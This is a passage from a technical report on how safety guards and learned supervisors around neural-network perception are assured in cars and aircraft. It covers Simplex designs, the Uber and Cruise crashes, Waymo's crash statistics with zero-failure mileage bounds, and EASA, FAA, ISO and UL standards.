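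Bloomfield and Rushby call their own position the *dependability* perspective, which places as little trust as possible in AI components and surrounds them with guards. The *trustworthiness* perspective seeks assurance for the AI itself, through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), that the trustworthiness approach typically provides little credible assurance. Winther and Fredriksen add that making a network safe enough to trust may mean restricting it so much that it loses much of its value.

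The dependability perspective is convincing for the drone, but harder to apply to a car. Winther and Fredriksen write that lidar or radar with simple rules can provide collision avoidance, but this does not answer Ferreira and colleagues' objection that such a guard cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as torn between guards that engineers can assure but passengers may find unacceptable, and guards that behave acceptably but lack assurance. They conclude that cars need both perspectives. In their 2025 paper, they call for research on AI-based checkers that are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Demonstrating that still requires assuring a network, though perhaps one with an easier task, such as detecting that something is in the road without identifying it.

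Diverse sensors help when their weaknesses differ. A dark coat at night may hide a person from a camera but not from lidar. The system then has to combine the sensors' results, which can introduce new errors, as the 2018 Uber crash showed.

### Letting a guard use a network's output

Bansal and colleagues try to make a conventional guard less crude by giving it some of the network's knowledge. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose guard detects obstacles with lidar and a geometric algorithm instead of a network. Its designers proved that the algorithm finds any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height $y$ satisfies

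$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. A low object has to be closer before detection is certain, so the proof also limits the car's speed. Take $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres as an illustration. The guard is certain to find an obstacle 80 centimetres high from 60 metres away, and one 40 centimetres high from 20 metres. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7.5 m/s², it can travel at up to about 95 km/h and still stop for the taller obstacle, but only about 50 km/h for the shorter one.

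This means the proof can use information about the world that does not come from a neural network. But the guard cannot identify an obstacle or determine whether it is in the car's lane, and its only response is to stop the car.

In Synergistic Simplex, the guard also receives the lane markings that the driving network has detected. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid a verified component to rely on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues therefore work out which of the network's outputs the guard may use, according to how each output relates to the function that the guard protects, obstacle detection:

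- The guard may use an *independent* output, one with no chain of dependence to or from obstacle detection.
- It may not use an *upstream* output, on which obstacle detection depends, because one fault could then defeat both the network and the guard.
- They exclude *downstream* outputs, which depend on obstacle detection, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

They prove that the guard still prevents the collision if obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. Perception Simplex offers the same guarantee. They argue that relying on lane detection adds no new assumption, since a car that detects its lane incorrectly is in danger anyway, as it would be if its brakes failed.

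Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.2, an unguarded obstacle error causes one with probability 0.9, and a lane error makes the guard fail half of the time. By Bansal and colleagues' formulas, the accident probability when both functions fail is 0.92 without a guard, 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.2 with Perception Simplex. They accept the added risk to reduce needless stops, and note that neither design guarantees anything in this case.

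How much that matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. In the theorem, "independent" means that neither function feeds the other, but their errors can still be statistically related. In the test car, a single end-to-end network called TransFuser++ produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun could cause errors in the lane and obstacle outputs at once. If the two outputs share an early stage of the network, a fault there could also reach the guard through the lane markings, which is the kind of path the rule on upstream outputs is meant to prevent.

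They tested the design in a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic, and made the network ignore a stationary obstacle. Each result comes from ten runs:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle close to the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided every time | Finished every run |
| Perception Simplex | Never collided | Finished 10% of runs |
| Synergistic Simplex | Never collided | Finished 70% of runs |

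The improvement from 10% to 70% is large, although Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. In a separate simulator, the guard reported the obstacle to a planning program instead of overriding it immediately, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

Ten runs without a collision would support only an upper bound of 26% on the collision rate, so the safety claim depends on the proof. The proof assumes working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues note that the proof also holds for objects moving away from the car, as on a divided highway. It does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road.

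### General vision models as supervisors

The supervisors described so far mostly learned from one narrow set of images. A general model, trained on a wide range of text and pictures, might recognise a mattress on a pedestrian's back without having been trained on driving data. The failure predictor that worked for Zimmermann and colleagues already relied on a general vision network, and the newest models can do far more.

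*FlowBench* (2026) compares such models with people on spatial questions. On real images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than the human participants in every category. It answered 94.2% of questions about relative position correctly, against 87.2% for people. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near, it scored 85.6%, against 71.3% for people. The comparison is only indicative because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On simulated scenes, people beat all the base models. A supervisor that got one in seven distance questions wrong, as GPT-6 Astra did on real images, would still be a poor basis for a braking decision.

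Average accuracy also doesn't show how consistently a model judges the same object. Suppose a general model judges any single image correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. Over 20 images of the same pedestrian, it makes at least one mistake about a third of the time. If one rejection suppresses braking for the rest of the encounter, as in SMIRK, a single mistake can keep the car from braking for that pedestrian.

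According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the most widely recognised hazard of learned perception is that a small change in sensor data can abruptly change the interpretation. If a slightly different coat or background changes a model's output, tests on one set of pedestrians are weak evidence of how the model will perform on another.

Using models from two companies may not provide much diversity. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with people's across many psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. It attributes this mostly to task difficulty, which also makes failures coincide in Littlewood and Rushby's formula. These were not driving tasks, and the two models disagreed on some experiments. Still, a developer who pairs two general models would have to measure their shared failures before claiming any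 benefit.

A general model may therefore catch more errors than the supervisors in earlier experiments, but it can't be assumed to be perfect either. Zheng and colleagues recommend using such models as assistants whose work something else can check. For example, a model could propose a guard's program, and a conventional proof checker could accept or reject it. The model would then not be part of the running system, and a mistake in its proposal would matter only if the checker or the specification were also wrong. This could make conventional guards cheaper to build and verify, but the guard would still need a way to detect pedestrians without a neural network.

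## What accidents and fleet records show

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision and its software tracked her until impact, but the car failed to brake.

### Detected for 5.6 seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence below. The last column is a rough calculation from the recorded speeds and times, and ignores the time brakes take to reach full force.

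| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Steady braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Stationary and next lane, alternating | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
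| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it kept starting again from a single point and never predicted that the woman would cross the road. It never consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which would have allowed it to predict the crossing from her speed. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

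The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. By then, stopping in time required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 m/s². It then withheld braking for one second, as designed, while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay, and the operator received no alert until it ended. Even then, the software planned only a gentle slowdown, because it did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

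The operator was supposed to take over if the system failed, but she spent most of the six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but that record is weak evidence of how they would handle pedestrians crossing mid-block at night, unless the cars had met many such pedestrians.

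### Which supervisor would have caught it

A supervisor that checks for missed objects would not have raised an alarm, because the car had detected the woman. One that checks for unfamiliar images might have flagged a person pushing a bicycle in the dark, but the log does not show whether her image was unusual. A supervisor like SMIRK's, which can only cancel braking, could have made matters worse.

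The clearest warning was in the sequence of classifications and positions. A supervisor could have compared each predicted position with the next measured one. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the woman would stay still, but she moved 1.4 metres if she was walking at 1.4 metres per second. An alarm 4.2 seconds before impact would have left time to stop with braking of about 2.5 m/s². This check needs the tracked positions but no neural network of its own. One crash can't show how often it would raise false alarms, which Uber was already worried about.

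The car also had a conventional guard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it whenever Uber's system took control. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results may be optimistic. These impact speeds also seem inconsistent with the NTSB's report that the system could reduce speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, since slowing from about 43 mph to below 10 mph is a reduction of at least 33 mph.

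After the crash, Uber kept an object's past positions when its class changed, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that Uber replayed the crash data through its revised software. Uber said the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

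### When the fallback causes the harm

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at around 7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, which injured the woman further. Pulling over is sensible after one car scrapes another, because it clears the lane. One of the car's cameras still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what they do after a collision.

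To meet the earlier requirement that a fallback create no new hazard, the car must therefore check its surroundings again before each new movement. If it cannot tell where the person is, it should not move. But standing still can also be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a driverless taxi from Alphabet's Waymo that had stopped in a freeway lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

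A human fallback can fail too. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its stop arms extended and sent a remote worker the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Requesting help was correct, so a test that scored a supervisor only on that decision would have counted this case as a success.

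### Robotaxi injury records

Waymo has by far the most informative public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The first three rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages:

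| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods from its peer-reviewed papers and crash reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the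 kind people normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge which crashes belonged in that second group. They found 64 in driverless operation, so the results for individual cities are less certain.

The L.A. Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that total reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road, and its reports include minor contacts. Of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

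The comparison group is easier to criticise, because average human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and many drive old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, based on Waymo's figures. The company says that rear-end crashes are about a quarter of all crashes and that emergency braking prevents about half of them. Emergency braking would therefore reduce crashes by about one eighth, far less than 82%.

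A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared Waymo's record over 25 million miles with that of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. There is still no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver is therefore well supported for the places and conditions covered, as is the claim about serious injuries. The serious-injury count is only three, but even allowing for chance, the 95% upper limit is about 13% of the expected number, provided the human estimate is right. Neither claim extends to snow, which these cities rarely get. The reduction in injury crashes also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

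No similar claim is possible for the other robotaxi companies. They must report crashes, but the IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure bound to road deaths. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

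$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of this, but they were not free of deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars, two of them within those miles. In San Francisco in January 2025, a crash involving several vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo. The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. The L.A. Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three collisions.

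With two deaths, the numerator in the formula rises from 3.0 to 6.3, and the required distance becomes about 578 million miles. The observed rate of 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles is below the human rate, but the upper limit is 2.3, about twice the human rate. Adding the Dallas death would raise the required distance to about 711 million miles. The record therefore doesn't yet show that Waymo matches human drivers on deaths. Waymo also considers its mileage too low for a separate result on deaths.

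Leaving out the deaths that were not Waymo's fault would bring its count to zero, but a fair comparison would then have to leave out the same kind of death from the human rate. If that halved the human rate, the required distance would double to 550 million miles. Counting every death against Waymo is also unfair, because the national rate divides deaths by the miles of all traffic, while this calculation attributes a crash between several vehicles entirely to the one Waymo in it. The national rate also includes highways and rural roads, so 275 million miles is only a rough guide for a city taxi.

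Waymo's total also combines miles from all its software and hardware versions, because dividing them would leave too few for each version. The total is therefore much weaker evidence about the version released last week.

The record also falls far short of the aviation standard. At an assumed average of 20 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 14 million hours. Even if no failures had occurred in that time, the record would only support a failure rate below about 2 in 10 million per hour, which is some 200 times the aviation limit.

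### What the records leave out

A crash rate measures the whole vehicle, including its sensors, its driving software, any supervisors and the remote staff. Suppose one company's network makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its supervisor catches 99.9% of these errors. Another company's network makes such an error every 10 million miles and its supervisor catches none. Both fleets have one uncaught error every 10 million miles, so their crash records could look the same. If the first company then expands to a city where its supervisor catches only 99% of errors, it will have ten times as many uncaught errors, even if the network performs as well as before.

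To separate the supervisor's contribution from the network's, a company would have to publish how often the supervisor intervened and in how many of those cases the network was wrong. Those figures would still cover only the errors that the supervisor caught. Finding the others requires reviewing drives in which the supervisor accepted a wrong answer and no accident followed.

Waymo's safety page offers release notes and files on the miles driven, individual crashes, the comparison with human drivers and the areas where the cars drove. It lists no file of supervisor interventions, emergency stops or requests for remote help. The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers follow the same rule, but it can omit harm caused by a fallback. The comparison excludes freeways, so it would leave out the freeway crash, which also would not count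 if neither of the other vehicles touched the stopped Waymo.

Injury rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet injured anyone. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether a software recall had kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…* (2026). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents do not affect its injury rate. In Infobae's report, Koopman warns that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

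Before releasing a new version, Waymo argues in a safety case that its cars are safe enough. It later uses its crash record to check that claim, but does not present the record as proof.

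## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the federal regulator intervenes later if it finds a defect. California also requires a permit for driverless cars. Aircraft makers need approval before their products enter service. Aviation guidance now calls for supervisors around neural networks, but none of the main standards for aircraft or cars sets a maximum miss rate for a learned supervisor.

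### What EASA asks of a supervisor

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The rules are not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply these general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

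Until then, applicants work from EASA's concept papers, which are guidance unless EASA makes them binding for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, requires an applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first concept paper. The second paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June that adds advanced automation (Level 3), where the responsible person may be remote or absent.

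According to Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, certification guidance requires a supervisor to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check that they match the training distribution. A conventional guard can do much of the monitoring by reading the altitude, time of day and weather. Checking for a match with the training distribution calls for an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which is usually learned. Neither check is designed to catch the network's errors on ordinary images.

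EASA covers those errors mainly through evidence about the network itself. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare the European and American approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They write that one of EASA's objectives calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on the examples used to develop it.

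A textbook bound shows why this is hard. Suppose training selects one network out of $N$ possible ones, using $n$ independent examples. With confidence $1-\delta$, its true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A network with 10 million weights of 8 bits each has $2^{80{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. After training on a million images, the formula allows a gap of about 530 percentage points, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. A one-point gap would take about 277 billion images. Newer theory gives tighter limits for some networks, but it is far simpler to test the finished network on new images. $N$ is then 1, and 10,000 images give a gap of 1.5 points at 99% confidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. EASA has run a research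 project, MLEAP, on how to obtain quantifiable guarantees.

Both calculations assume that the images in operation come from the same source as the sample. Under EASA's guidance, the supervisor is meant to keep that assumption true by detecting when conditions have changed. It therefore supports the evidence about the network without replacing any of it, and it gives less support the more unfamiliar inputs it misses.

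In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that organisations will have to keep monitoring the network after approval by defining measurable performance indicators, detecting deviations and keeping traceable records. The network may not learn while in service, and developers must introduce retrained versions through a documented change process. This monitoring can reveal that a network has become worse over several months, but it can't stop the aircraft from acting on an individual wrong answer.

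### How critical a learned component may be

In aviation, each piece of software has a development assurance level (DAL), from A for the most critical to E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only below level B, and only if developers train them offline on labelled examples.

The level sets how rigorous the development must be. It is not itself a failure rate, but on large aircraft each level corresponds to a class of failure with its own usual limit. The last two columns apply the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence:

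| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 30,000 years |
| B | Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 300 years |
| C | Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 3 years |
| D | Minor | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 11 days |

EASA's limit is close to the point where testing becomes impractical, but Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance techniques. They expect EASA to revisit it as those improve.

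In conventional systems, designers can sometimes develop one part of a critical function less rigorously if an independent part protects against its errors. EASA does not allow less rigor for a learned component simply because it is one part of a larger system, so a developer who adds an anomaly detector must still meet the full requirements for the network. It is less clear whether an independent, fully verified guard would justify less rigor.

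EASA (2026) states the underlying principle most clearly, in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It writes that a tool aviation organisations use on the ground may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A proof checker that examines a proposed guard program comes close to full, independent verification. A learned supervisor does not, because it checks only whether an input or answer looks normal, and it may have learned from the same images as the network.

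### The joint standard and the FAA

EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working on a common standard for machine learning since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the draft. The draft standard covers a learned component from requirements and data through training to the installed software. Its first issue goes only up to level C, so developers cannot use it for a component that the safety assessment places higher.

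A first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and publication of ED-324 has slipped from June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, should follow in mid-2027.

Both EASA and the FAA take part in this work, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs, and then to show that the installed system meets them. The FAA uses "unintended behavior" for whatever a network does with inputs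 outside its ODD. An applicant could use a supervisor to control that behaviour, but would presumably have to supply measurements of the supervisor too.

So far the FAA has no general rules for learned components and decides case by case what evidence to accept. The first case it worked through was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could show compliance. The FAA did not relax its requirements because the network was only one part of a larger program. The agreement shows that a neural network can pass through the existing process, but this network calculates an altitude from flight data and doesn't recognise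 anything in images.

### A verified guard around an untrusted function

ASTM International's F3269 is a standard practice for limiting the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. It first appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. It applies the Simplex design, in which a safety monitor can switch control from an untrusted controller, here a neural network or other hard-to-verify software, to a recovery function.

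The developer has to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level that the hazard requires, and show that the handover happens early enough. The evidence for the complex function can then be much weaker. For the drone with a geofence, the developer would mainly have to provide evidence for the assumptions in the earlier proof.

No other document discussed here gives a supervisor as much credit, but a learned supervisor would be hard to qualify for that role. The developer would have to verify a neural-network monitor to the level the hazard requires, and current European guidance offers no way to do that at levels A and B. A monitor that reads altitude and speed is easier to qualify, but it can enforce only limits that can be expressed in terms of altitude and speed.

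F3269 is also voluntary, so a developer who wants to rely on it must persuade the regulator to accept it for the aircraft in question. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that F3269's approach has precedents. They say engineers have long used commercial software and "software of uncertain pedigree" inside critical systems by giving it little or no credit in the safety argument and relying on the parts around it.

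### Has anyone certified learned perception?

The strongest candidate in aviation is PilotEye, a camera system that looks for other aircraft and alerts the pilot. Its developer, the Swiss company Daedalean, applied for approval in December 2021, and the expected approval date has moved repeatedly. Daedalean's roadmap scheduled level C certification for 2023 and a level B upgrade, which could control an aircraft in an emergency landing, for 2024. AIN's *Daedalean Building Blocks Toward AI Powered Autonomy* (2024) gave an expected date of the end of 2024 or early 2025. By June 2025 the regulators had completed two of four audits, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gave an expected date of the end of that year.

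EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then said that an AI-based traffic-detection system could be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. He did not name the product in that report, but PilotEye fits the description. The defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 (Destinus, 2026). The press release's standard description of Daedalean calls its technology "certified", but the release names no certified product and reports no approval. Daedalean sought Level C for PilotEye, but there appears to be no public announcement that either regulator has approved the system.

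In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described certification as the obstacle to moving AI beyond decision support.

Level C was plausible because of how PilotEye is meant to be used. The pilots' association AOPA describes it as a redundancy to existing traffic-avoidance systems, and the pilot decides how to respond to an alert. If PilotEye misses an aircraft, the pilot still has those systems and can still look out of the window. But existing equipment can't detect a glider that transmits no signal, so if PilotEye misses one, the pilot can only find it by looking. PilotEye would also be most useful in this situation.

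Daedalean meant its argument to depend on more than the pilot. An earlier joint report by EASA and the company analyses runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for visual traffic detection, and the hazards of the whole function. Soudain also said continuous safety assessment would support the approved system in service.

Outside airworthiness, a learned image detector has passed official certification. SeeTrue (2026) announced in January that its software for finding prohibited items in scanned baggage had completed testing under the European Civil Aviation Conference. The certification supports a procedure called "image on alarm only", in which security staff see an image only if the equipment raises an alarm. Staff can correct a false alarm but not a miss, because they never see an image that raised no alarm. A regulator can accept a learned detector whose misses no person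 reviews, although the scanners also carry their own certified detection equipment. The risk also differs from that in airworthiness, because one missed pocketknife rarely leads to a catastrophe.

Cars with learned perception are on the road in large numbers. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, while European authorities approve the vehicle or the driving system as a whole. Neither process establishes that the perception network meets a stated failure rate.

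### What the car standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with harm that occurs when nothing is broken, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. The standard calls the low sun a triggering condition. Developers look for such conditions, change the design to reduce the risk, and test both known dangerous scenarios and general driving, which may reveal new ones.

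A supervisor is one possible design change. In the braking car, it could detect that the sun has saturated part of the image and reduce the speed. The developer would then have to show that the supervisor detects the glare in time and that the car can stop for a pedestrian at the lower speed. This evidence covers only glare, so the developer also needs a validation target for triggering conditions that nobody has identified. For example, if a company accepts at most one dangerous needless stop in 10,000 hours, the zero-failure bound requires 30,000 hours without one. The standard lets the developer choose the acceptance criterion, but the developer has to justify it.

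ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approaches of SOTIF and ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument specific to the AI system, supported by safety requirements, evidence about the data, tests and analysis of the remaining errors. Runtime monitoring can be part of the architecture, and the developer must plan how to monitor the system's performance after release. The standard partly fills the gap that Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262 by giving developers agreed steps for handling a component they can't fully specify. Like SOTIF, however, it has no universal pass mark for a supervisor, so developers still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

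UL 4600 applies to complete autonomous products. The manufacturer writes a safety case and has someone independent assess it. The standard lists many topics that the case must address but doesn't prescribe a design or accident rate. Its most useful contribution for supervisors is the safety performance indicator, which ties a measurement and its threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

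Suppose a safety case claims that the supervisor accepts at most 1% of the detector's errors. Reviewers examine a random sample of drives and find 400 detector errors, of which the supervisor accepted nine. If the claim were true, they would expect at most four, and would see nine or more only about 2% of the time. The company should then investigate and perhaps restrict the cars, well before a change could appear in the injury record.

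Few outsiders can check such indicators. Manufacturers choose them, and UL 4600 does not oblige a company to publish the results.

### Process, performance and authority

Most of these documents combine several types of evidence, but they place the main burden differently.

| Main burden | Examples | What it can establish about a supervisor | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disciplined development process | ED-324, EASA's learning assurance, ISO/PAS 8800 | Developers specified, built and tested it methodically | How often it misses errors |
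| Measured performance | The FAA's required properties, SOTIF validation targets, UL 4600 indicators | Its miss rate in the conditions sampled | Very rare errors and new conditions |
| Limits on the network's authority | ASTM F3269, advisory systems with a pilot | A verified guard prevents a stated hazard, or a person can still intervene | Hazards the guard cannot sense, or a person who fails to notice |

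Process evidence works well for ordinary software partly because engineers can trace a fault to a line of code. Good records of a network's training images don't show how it will respond to a pedestrian carrying a mattress. Performance measurements give more direct evidence of this, but only for the cases in the sample. Of these approaches, only limiting the network's authority could realistically support a level A claim for a hazard that a conventional guard can sense.

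A pilot is a weaker check on a neural network than a verified guard is. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it asks whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The operator in the Uber crash had full authority to brake but was looking down. If pilots who fly with a traffic detector gradually look outside less, a missed detection becomes more dangerous than it was when the safety assessment classified the detector as an aid.

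### Too lax or too strict?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. In Halldale's report, it argues that "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand, are unsuitable for safety-critical use and that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers. It also warns that an AI system may invent an answer at the edge of its ODD without telling the user. A supervisor is supposed to prevent this, but pilots have little reason to trust one if nobody has established its miss rate.

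The same complaint is stronger for cars. A company can follow every step in the standards, choose its own acceptance criterion, hire its own assessor and put the car on public roads, where other people share the risk. None of this guarantees that an outsider will see how often the supervisor failed.

Developers argue that caution can also do harm. In TechRadar's *Daedalean*, the company's founder, Luuk van Dijk, said that in tests its system saw much better and further than a person. It watches the whole sky at once and can recognise a small Cessna at three nautical miles, which gives the pilot 45 seconds at a closing speed of 240 knots. If the claim is right, each year of delay leaves pilots without a warning that could prevent some collisions. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers would benefit from a simpler process, similarly warn that duplicated work for American and European regulators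 could delay useful safety systems or make them too expensive.

A longer detection range doesn't show that the system helps pilots. Van Dijk conceded that it worked well only in good visibility at the time, and a detector that often mistakes birds or clouds for aircraft could distract pilots from real traffic. The relevant comparison is between pilots with and without the system, including any change in how much they look outside. For a system that only advises the pilot, a trial could make that comparison at modest risk. Such a trial would be a poor basis for approving the emergency landing system that Daedalean once planned for 2024, because the network would control the aircraft and a pilot might be unable to take over.

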